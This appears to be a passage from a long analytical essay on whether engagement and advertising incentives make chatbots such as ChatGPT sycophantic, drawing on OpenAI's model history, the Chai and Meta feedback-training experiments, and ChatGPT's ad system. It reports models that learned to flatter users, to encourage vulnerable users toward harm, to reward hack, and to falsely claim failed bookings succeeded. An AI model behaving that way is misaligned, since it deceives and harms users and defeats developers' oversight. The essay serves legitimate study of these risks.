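The protests are weak evidence that subscribers wanted moral agreement itself. They told OpenAI that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style and used it for creative work. Some had come to see it as a friend. Others said it affirmed and validated them when they needed it. That is closer to what the sister might want, but an assistant can comfort her without calling her brother selfish.

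Within weeks of releasing GPT-5, OpenAI tried to make it warmer without making it more sycophantic. It added small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement. The developer who started the thread complained that "Great question!" was already appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

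In September the company went further against some customers' wishes by making ChatGPT able to switch to a more careful model for individual messages when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. Willison (2025) reposted Turley's explanation, which acknowledged strong reactions from GPT-4o's users.

### Code Orange, and after

In October, Turley sent all OpenAI employees an announcement he labelled a "Code Orange", according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

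Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no instruction to make ChatGPT agree with people more, and a company can raise daily use in other ways, such as faster answers or new features. Still, the announcement linked the safer model to weak growth, two months after Turley had described usage as healthy. He made those comments in August, four days after the launch, which was too early to see a gradual loss of interest. Competitors were also improving, so the later weakness may have had little to do with GPT-5's personality.

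The same month, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. Customers could now choose a personality, such as candid, quirky or friendly, so OpenAI no longer had to set one level of warmth for everyone.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" as Google's models improved. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that he was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more speculative projects. In his memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann's summary of their story, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. He also said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' choices between pairs of answers.

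Tangermann took this as a willingness to accept more sycophancy in return for engagement. That goes beyond the evidence, because user signals can also show where a model is wrong or unhelpful, and OpenAI could have kept its sycophancy score as a counterweight. But the April update had shown that giving users' preferences more weight in training can make a model more sycophantic, and OpenAI had promised afterwards to block a release over bad behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. Users' opinions continued to shape its models, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

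OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. According to To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the decision.

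The 0.1% figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because it is a share of all users. Only those paying at least $20 a month could select the model, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. Even so, the money at stake was modest. Fortune (2026) put the number of daily GPT-4o users at about 100,000. If all of them had paid $20 a month and then cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year. To Vima suggests there could have been hundreds of thousands, but the loss would still be small for a company that investors valued at about $500 billion.

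By early February, a California judge had ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI be consolidated. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The courts had not decided whether ChatGPT was to blame. Such cases count towards L, the expected loss, and OpenAI faced them long after the A/B test that favoured HH had ended.

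### Was the revenue model to blame?

Even without advertising, an AI company can choose a more agreeable assistant because people return to it, as OpenAI did before ChatGPT had ads. Turley told Heath that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximize time in the product, because people use ChatGPT for free and subscribe if they like it. He may well have been right about time, but HH did better on return visits.

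It is harder to say that subscriptions caused the choice. Every user paid in the invented subscription business described earlier, but ChatGPT had a large free audience. If one in 20 free users retained by an update later subscribes, and a subscriber is worth $100, each retained free user is worth only $5 on average, before the cost of serving them. Subscription income alone would give a company a fairly weak reason to seek daily visits from people who pay nothing.

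Investors may have given OpenAI a stronger incentive. It needed billions of dollars from them for staff, chips and data centres, and a fast-growing audience helped to justify its valuation. Dividing $500 billion by the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in autumn 2025 gives $625 per weekly user. This estimate is crude because the valuation also reflected business sales and hopes for future models, but it shows how a free user can add far more to a company's valuation than to its current income. OpenAI also had broad ambitions for ChatGPT, which a leaked strategy paper from early 2025 described as a "super assistant" that would compete even with human interaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

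On this view, HH is evidence about fast-growing companies that depend on investors, however they make money. A small, profitable subscription service with no plans to raise money might have listened to Model Behavior. If so, keeping ads out of assistants would not remove the incentive, because the pressure to grow would remain.

OpenAI may have had future advertising in mind, but neither the employees' account nor OpenAI's own links the April decision to ads. A company that expects to sell ads later has a reason to build a daily habit now, but return visits also help subscriptions, so the choice of metric doesn't show which motive OpenAI had. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman's code red memo delayed OpenAI's work on advertising. That work had therefore begun by early December 2025, but the memo came seven months after HH.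 If anything, the memo is evidence against an advertising motive, because Altman postponed a new source of income to make ChatGPT more popular.

The rollback is the best evidence that the incentive has limits. Public ridicule was enough to make OpenAI withdraw a version that had won its A/B test, and it did so within days, before it could have learned much about cancellations. But ridicule works best against flattery that is obvious in a screenshot, and the answers to the sister and her brother would each look like reasonable advice. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned in Goldman's article that a company trying to train sycophancy away might instead teach a model to avoid it only when it would be obvious. Such a model would cause fewer scandals but could still tell both siblings that they were right.

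In April users complained of too much flattery, and in August others complained that GPT-5 was cold. This fits the idea that customers prefer a certain level of agreement, with HH above it and GPT-5 below it for at least some of them, though the complaints came from a vocal minority each time. OpenAI withdrew HH from everyone after the April complaints. After the August complaints, it kept GPT-5 as the default and for six months offered GPT-4o, the more agreeable model, only to subscribers.

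## What happens when chatbots are trained on approval or conversation length

HH's A/B test could not show whether agreement itself brought people back to ChatGPT. Other researchers have run narrower tests, in which they trained a chatbot on one kind of feedback or used that feedback to choose its replies. These tests bear on a popular argument that rewarding time in an app makes a chatbot mirror its user. The argument has four steps:

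1. A company favours whichever version of its chatbot people use for longer or more often.
2. People use a chatbot for longer, or more often, when it agrees with them.
3. Training on usage, or choosing between versions by usage, therefore makes the chatbot more agreeable, even if nobody intends it.
4. Because the chatbot has information about each user, it can fit its agreement to that user's values.

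The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* (2025), argued that constant validation makes people spend more time talking to a model. He compared it to dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into doing things they would rather not do. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing ads, wrote in a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next that OpenAI reportedly already optimized for daily active users, probably by encouraging the model to flatter people. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on using chatbots for mental health support, describes validation as the mechanism that sustains engagement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng's team concluded that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement, although their experiments measured only stated intentions.

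Some companies, including OpenAI, track return visits. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, went further. It selected replies to keep conversations going and published an account of how it did so.

### Chai's test of longer conversations

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with GPT-J, a fairly small language model. They had trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. They wanted to know which replies held people's attention, but paying people to label millions of replies would have cost too much. Instead, they used proxy labels, treating users' behaviour as a judgement of each reply.

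Under one label, a reply counted as good if the user sent a set number of further messages, and as bad if it came just before the user left. Under another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the app's retry button to get a different one.

The team then trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, as a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to earn a good label. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This changed which replies users saw without changing the chatbot itself. Suppose the brother complains to a Chai character about his sister. If a draft that asks what she said next scores 0.8, and a draft that suggests apologizing scores 0.6, he never sees the suggestion.

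In a 30-day A/B test, the researchers compared versions of a chatbot that used one of three reward models with the same chatbot without one. They measured conversation length by the number of messages a user sent per session, and retention by whether new users were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
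| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 100 of 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 12.1% increase raises that to about 112.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. Here, different replies encouraged longer use and more frequent use, although the two are interchangeable in the time-on-app argument. A company that depends on subscriptions would do better to avoid bad replies than to prolong each session, although combining the two worked best.

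These effects are much larger than the 1% retention gain in the invented examples, but they are a poor guide to what agreement is worth. GPT-J was a weak model even in 2023, and some of the gain may have come from discarding replies that made no sense. The experiment supports the claim that a company can use people's behaviour to find replies that bring them back, but Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether those replies agreed with the user. On an app full of fictional characters, the reply that keeps someone writing could be a plot twist or a quarrel.

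### Meta's test of approval

Two years later, Meta trained a chatbot on approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the hearts that users could add to replies from the Meta AI assistant. Only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a user's first-day replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of that user being active in the second week.

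The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts carried. Users gave the version with a small weight 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without predicted hearts. They gave the version with a larger weight 28% more, but its helpfulness score fell by about 16%. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

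The heart-trained models also became more likely to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart as they sign off, and the models learned this pattern. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the developers wanted. A company trying to maximize time in its app would want conversations to continue.

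Training on approval, conversation length or return visits could therefore favor three different answers to the sister. An assistant might tell her she is right and wish her a restful evening to earn a heart. It could prolong the conversation by agreeing with her, by defending her brother and starting an argument, or by asking more questions. afaqs! reported that Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram, complained in 2025 about assistants that ask "another little question" after every answer to increase engagement. Some companion apps prolong use by making people feel guilty about saying goodbye, which also doesn't require agreeing with them. The answer most likely to bring her back next month might be a proposal that her brother accepts.

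The most visible change in Meta's heart-trained models was a more cheerful tone, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the models also agreed with users more. But a change in tone can come with more agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve people's wellbeing, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches a model to confuse emotional support with endorsement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports experimental evidence of a similar effect. Training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief.

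Training on approval does not have to make a chatbot more deferential. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) made models more receptive, so that they engaged more with the user's view without deferring to it more. They warn that some tests of sycophancy count ordinary receptiveness as a fault. A company that trains on user approval could in principle keep the warmth and remove the deference, but it would have to measure the two separately.

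### Does agreement keep people talking?

The argument depends most heavily on the claim that agreement prolongs use, and the evidence for that claim is thin. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

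These messages flatter people and deepen their attachment, but they differ from telling a sister that she is right about a bill. It is also unclear whether the messages draw people in, since someone already absorbed in a conversation may prompt the chatbot to send them. Moore and colleagues recruited people who had come to harm, so their results cannot show how ordinary users respond.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found almost no correlation between how uncritically a chatbot seemed to agree and how much the people rating it intended to use it. They were less inclined to use chatbots that seemed fawning and more inclined to use ones that seemed excited. The near-zero correlation could mean that agreement doesn't matter, or that people prefer a certain level of it and some of the chatbots agreed more than that and others less. Similarly, Naveed and Fain's participants exchanged about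 as many messages with the sycophantic versions as with the others.

Disagreement can hold some people's interest. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots, those who picked the challenging one were more likely to value its objective advice than those who picked the sycophantic one. Noticing flattery can also drive people away. Some of the Reddit users whose posts Noshin and colleagues studied stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. But recognizing flattery doesn't reliably protect people from it, since participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* who recognized it still felt drawn to it.

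### What the study of 981 people can show

People who worry about how much time users spend in chatbot apps often cite an experiment that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in autumn 2024. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

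Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. By the end of the study, those who spent more time with it were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally, and socialized less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

The result does not show that longer use caused the harm, because participants largely chose how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use ChatGPT. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the season caused the average changes over the month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested prompting people to take breaks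 during very long sessions, but the company did not adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm.

People randomly assigned to the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The slower pace of speech may explain part of the gap between voice and text, but both voice groups were speaking, so it is less likely to explain the gap between them. Because assignment was random, the results suggest that a developer can lengthen use by changing how a chatbot sounds and behaves. Fang and colleagues did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people, so the study cannot show whether agreement would also lengthen use.

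### Training on users who reward the wrong thing

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how training on user feedback changes a model when some users reward harmful replies. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so they had language models play the users. They started with a small Llama model that had already gone through safety training, collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies, trained it on them, and repeated the process.

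In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings when it encouraged them. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds of training. In another setting, users asked political questions that hinted at their opinions. The model agreed with them fairly often before training, and afterwards it strongly endorsed even extreme views.

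The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a small share of users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. A short background description of each user implied either that the person was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while treating everyone else properly. It still did so when the descriptions no longer marked the vulnerable users as gullible.

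Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and each gives one thumbs-up for the kind of reply they like. Twenty vulnerable users like encouragement, and the other 980 like sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, while giving everyone encouragement gets 20. A model that can tell the users apart gets all 1,000. Similarly, if siblings in a moral disagreement each rewarded the assistant for taking their side, it would get the most approval by agreeing with each of them. It could do this because their messages show which side they are on.

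Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour barely declined, though the model did better on standard safety tests. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a setting where the chatbot booked travel, training on ratings had taught it to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it stopped doing this but learned to talk people out of booking.

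Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. A company that checked only average behaviour could release such a model without noticing the problem.

The experiment is strong evidence that training can exploit a weakness in users' feedback, but Williams and colleagues built that weakness into the simulation. They also rewarded the model for ratings after one or two exchanges, not for time spent or return visits. When they tried training over as many as ten exchanges, the process became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. Retention would be even harder to train on. Han and colleagues note that it is difficult to predict from a model's replies because it depends on many other factors and takes a long time to observe.

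Some groups of people reward agreement with bad moral claims more than others do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers, focusing on cases where a user had made a moral or interpersonal claim that an AI grader judged invalid. On Chatbot Arena, the public site behind the LM Arena leaderboard, the preferred answer was more validating than the alternative more often than it was less validating, by a margin of 23 percentage points. Among paid workers who rated answers for Anthropic, the margin was 3 points. In a third collection, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, the preferred answer was slightly more often the less validating one. The Arena voters most resemble the people whose ratings a consumer app would collect, because they were ordinary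 users choosing the answers they liked.

Even so, Conlon and Schwardmann found no substantial trend toward sycophancy in newer models, whether they measured agreement or flattery. Developers may have corrected for the effect of such feedback, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or the effect may be weaker than in the simulations.

### Memory and mirroring

The last step of the argument has better support. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts from Reddit, with and without information from each student's history. Given a memory profile, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the student, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to find no fault with the post's writer. The increase was 33% for Claude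 Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly, so developers can apparently prevent the effect.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror political opinions, by asking students to rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The match improved only when the model had correctly inferred those views, which Claude Sonnet 4 did at least roughly for just 45% of the students. Mirroring may therefore be limited for people who use an assistant mainly for tasks that reveal little about their values, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

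Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users, whose messages included factual and moral claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made the models 7 percentage points more likely, on average, to let a claim stand when they should have challenged it. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the user. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was smaller when a long conversation about mathematics and science separated the profile from the message.

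Neither study trained a model to increase usage time or retention. The researchers only gave existing models information about the user, and most of the models became more agreeable. A company that adds memory to make its assistant more useful might therefore also increase mirroring, even if it never rewards engagement.

Memory may also give a company a reason to train for agreement that is unrelated to conversation length. Goedecke quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who was involved in launching an early memory feature. According to Parakhin, the team considered letting people see their own profiles, but hid them because people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". He blamed the same sensitivity for a round of training toward "extreme sycophancy". This is one insider's recollection of a company trying not to offend its users.

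## Advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026

Memory can make an assistant more agreeable, and OpenAI now also uses it to sell advertising. ChatGPT's ad system uses the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, past chats. Before ChatGPT had ads, pleasing a free user could earn OpenAI money only indirectly, through a later subscription or a higher valuation. Now OpenAI can also show ads each time that user returns. How much this strengthens OpenAI's incentive to please users depends on what it charges advertisers for, how much revenue a typical user brings in, and which conversations include ads.

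### From a US test to 89 countries

OpenAI set out five advertising principles on 16 January 2026, before it showed any ads. Besides its promises about time spent and user trust, it said ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that people would always have a way to avoid ads.

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free and Go plans. Subscribers to more expensive plans saw no ads, and neither did users whom OpenAI knew or predicted to be under 18. Free users could decline ads but then got fewer free messages a day.

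By 11 August, ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and that month OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* announced 31 more countries. The total was 63 by 24 September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026). It reached 89 on 21 October, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. By then, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch, including any who had advertised once and stopped.

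ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue was $1 billion at the end of August. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that it had been $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

The $3 billion run rate may overstate a full year's revenue, because advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* had already compared such figures to an ice cream brand projecting a year's income from its July sales. As a rough estimate, OpenAI would earn about $900 million from ads in 2026 if the rate rose steadily from zero in February to $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion in late November, then stayed at $3 billion through December.

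That would be far below the $2.5 billion in ad revenue that OpenAI had projected for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost*. It would also be less than 3% of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI expected from its whole business. Advertising still provides a small share of ChatGPT's funding, although OpenAI projected in the same forecast that ad revenue would reach $100 billion by 2030.

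### How OpenAI chooses an ad

Suppose the sister has finished arguing about her mother's care and asks ChatGPT to help her plan a weekend away. The ad system turns the context of her conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to find ads that might fit. A separate language model then interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. The system also checks each ad's relevance, the advertiser's budget and compliance with OpenAI's policies. An auction determines which ad appears and its price, and a final check can suppress an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes these steps.

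Advertisers can supply "context hints" about the conversations they want, but they can't buy a place in any particular one. They set a maximum bid, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI runs a second-price auction weighted by relevance, so a well-matched ad can beat a higher bid, and the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up.

In a textbook version of an ad auction, a country hotel bids $4 per click and scores 0.9 for relevance to the sister's weekend, while a luggage shop bids $5 and scores 0.6. The hotel wins because its bid times its relevance is 3.6, compared with 3.0 for the shop. If she clicks, the hotel pays $3.33, the bid at which it would have tied with the shop ($3.33 times 0.9 is 3.0). OpenAI therefore earns more when it understands what she wants, which gives it a reason to value what she reveals about herself.

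The model that answers the sister has no information about which ad she sees, according to Stellar Moments' summary of an interview with Asad Awan, who works on OpenAI's ads. If this separation holds, the hotel can't pay ChatGPT to recommend it. But the separation doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a company can prefer a more agreeable model without any advertiser's involvement. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it chose HH partly on the basis of return visits. It makes such choices during training and testing, long before the auction for a particular ad.

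### Which payments reward long use

At first, OpenAI charged advertisers for every thousand times it showed an ad. In May it added bidding per click. Advertisers can now also ask the system to look for people likely to buy something or sign up. According to OpenAI's billing instructions, advertisers using this option choose to pay by view or by click, not for the purchase itself. MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns* passed on a description that contradicts these instructions, in which advertisers pay only after a purchase.

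Charging advertisers per view rewards long use most directly. Suppose an advertiser pays $20 per thousand views, or 2 cents each, and ChatGPT shows the sister 50 more ads because she keeps chatting. OpenAI earns another dollar whether or not she notices them. If the advertiser instead pays $4 per click, and people click on one ad in 200, those 50 ads still earn a dollar on average. But if the extra conversation is idle talk, in which people click on only one ad in 2,000, they earn an average of 10 cents.

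Advertisers who pay by view would also eventually notice if ads in idle conversations didn't lead to sales. OpenAI gives them tools that track sales after someone sees or clicks on an ad, and a hotel that gets no bookings from idle conversations will bid less for views. Payment by view therefore fully rewards OpenAI for long use only while advertisers can't tell which views lead to sales.

OpenAI tells developers that when an advertiser pays per click but is aiming for purchases, its ad system favours clicks that are likely to lead to a sale. A short conversation with someone ready to buy is therefore worth more to OpenAI than a long one that offers sympathy. According to OpenAI, most campaigns used per-click or outcome-optimized bidding by the end of August. This probably weakens the financial reward for longer conversations. The effect is uncertain because OpenAI counted campaigns rather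 than spending, and advertisers still pay by view for some campaigns aimed at purchases.

Longer conversations also bring in no extra ad revenue if no advertiser buys the space. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two companies whose software lets advertisers buy space across many websites and apps. While ad space remains unsold, OpenAI gains more from finding advertisers than from keeping people talking. If enough advertisers buy the space, longer use will become more valuable.

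Advertisers pay for views, clicks and likely purchases, whether the assistant agrees with the sister or challenges her. Agreement raises ad revenue only if it produces more of these, and there is little evidence that it prolongs conversations.

### What an ad-supported user is worth

The $3 billion run rate divided by 1.2 billion weekly users is $2.50 per user per year. A Go subscriber paying $8 a month brings in $96 a year. The table shows the same comparison for other dates, using 1 billion weekly users for August and 1.2 billion for the rest.

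| Ad revenue per year | Per weekly user | As a share of the $96 Go fee |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion run rate, end of August 2026 | $1.00 | 1% |
| $2 billion run rate, before the holidays | $1.67 | 2% |
| $3 billion run rate, after Cyber Monday | $2.50 | 3% |
| $100 billion, OpenAI's projection for 2030 | $83 | 87% |

The revenue per user is a rough estimate. The run rate follows one of the busiest shopping periods of the year, so it probably overstates annual revenue per user. But the 1.2 billion users include subscribers who see no ads, people under 18, and people in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell ads. If only 800 million could see ads, the figure would be $3.75. The weekly count may also leave out people who see ads but use ChatGPT less than once a week, and including them would lower the figure.

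Ad revenue also varies widely between users. OpenAI probably earns far more from ads shown to an American who plans several holidays a year in ChatGPT than from ads shown to someone who uses it for homework in a country where ads began in October. The $96 is the US price, before subtracting the cost of serving a subscriber, and Go subscribers see ads as well as paying the fee. Still, the $96 is nearly forty times the average ad revenue per user, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

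So potential subscription fees may still give OpenAI a stronger reason than ad revenue to keep a free user. If one in 20 retained free users paid for Go for a year, fees would average $4.80 per retained user, almost twice the average from ads. Fees would match the ad average if one in 38 paid.

If the invented advertising business described earlier earned $2.50 a year from each user, the more agreeable version would leave it $115,000 worse off instead of $300,000 better off. The earlier example assumed $10 from each retained user and 25 cents from each extra hour. At $2.50 a year, someone who uses ChatGPT for five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year, brings in only about 8 cents an hour. Keeping an extra 10,000 users would then be worth $25,000, and two million extra hours, at a cost of 10 cents each, would lose $40,000. The business would still gain $100,000 from upgrades and have $200,000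 in expected losses.

OpenAI's limits on free use are consistent with extra use running at a loss. The company gives fewer messages to people who decline ads, and in January it presented ads as a way to offer more people ChatGPT with "fewer usage limits". If every extra message from a free user already made money, OpenAI would have little reason to ration them. But limits also push people towards paid plans, so they don't prove that extra use loses money.

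The 2030 projection would reverse the result. At $83 per user and 30 hours of use, each hour would bring in about $2.77, and the two million extra hours alone would bring in more than $5 million. This assumes that the number of users stays the same and that the extra hours are as profitable as the rest, and neither is likely. But if OpenAI believes its own projection, it has a reason to build users' habits before the revenue arrives, so the present $2.50 may understate the incentive its managers feel.

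### Conversations that carry no ads

When OpenAI announced the test, it excluded ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It wrote this rule for the test and did not include it in the five principles. In February the company said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Its guidance for advertisers still describes safeguards meant to keep ads out of sensitive contexts. In October OpenAI said these safeguards also cover emotionally vulnerable contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

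The restriction keeps ads out of many conversations in which people ask for moral approval, probably including the one about the siblings' quarrel. Arguments about abortion or immigration should fall under politics.

However, the list does not include moral questions as such. If the brother asks whether it would be wrong to skip a friend's wedding abroad because the flights cost too much, the system could treat this as a question about travel. The restriction also seems to limit which conversations can carry ads more than which companies can advertise. The October announcement gave advertising results for WeightWatchers, a weight-loss company, whose ads could presumably appear beside a request for recipes.

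OpenAI can also make money from the siblings' approval without showing ads in conversations about their quarrel. Suppose the sister has 200 conversations with ChatGPT in a year. The 20 about her family carry no ads, so the other 180 bring in the whole $2.50. If ChatGPT takes her brother's side and she moves all her questions to a competitor, OpenAI loses the income from those 180, even though the disagreement happened in a conversation without ads.

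OpenAI may also gain when a user feels understood, because she will probably reveal more about her plans, tastes and budget. If she allows personalization, this information can help OpenAI match ads to her in later chats. OpenAI would then have an incentive to earn her trust in one conversation so that it can sell advertising in another.

This argument holds only if people leave when an assistant disagrees with them, and the evidence for that is mixed. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants tended to prefer the sycophantic chatbot but dropped out at similar rates whichever chatbot they had. The sister might also keep using ChatGPT for travel and talk to a friend about her family troubles. The restriction does at least remove one bad incentive, because OpenAI earns no extra ad revenue by prolonging a conversation with someone in distress.

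OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent has a similar gap, because a company can keep it and still choose its models by how many people come back each day. Ten short visits may even be better for an ad seller than one long one, since each visit can bring a new subject and another chance of a sale. In June, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said that consumers really want usefulness and that the company is moving away from an economy based on attention, AdExchanger reported. That is a reasonable aim for ads sold by the click, but it doesn't settle how OpenAI would treat a version of ChatGPT that people return to because it flatters them.

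OpenAI's February announcement ended with a list of what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The list did not include the promise about time spent. OpenAI still says that all its advertising principles guide the business, so the omission doesn't show a change of policy. But outsiders can't check the promise without knowing which measures the company uses to decide whether to release a model.

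### Hitzig's warning and OpenAI's replies

Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, wrote an essay mainly about the risk of basing ads on what people have told ChatGPT. People have discussed their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs with it, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose. Hitzig warned that such ads could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. The essay did not argue that advertising is wrong in itself, and Hitzig accepted that ads could be an important source of money for AI, which is expensive to run.

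Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later versions, because a growing advertising business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and later abandoned such commitments. On this view, OpenAI's good behaviour in 2026 is weak evidence of how it will behave in 2030. The per-user figures support that part of the argument, since a company would give up much more by restraining itself at $83 per user than it does at $2.50.

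If OpenAI was already optimizing for daily users, as Hitzig suggested, ads would only strengthen an existing pressure to flatter them, which fits the choice of HH.

John Battelle, a writer on technology and media, expected the same drift. His *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) called the small sponsored links harmless enough and compared them to the first ads on Google and Facebook. He thought the pledges left OpenAI plenty of room, because the company also reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to deal with consumers.

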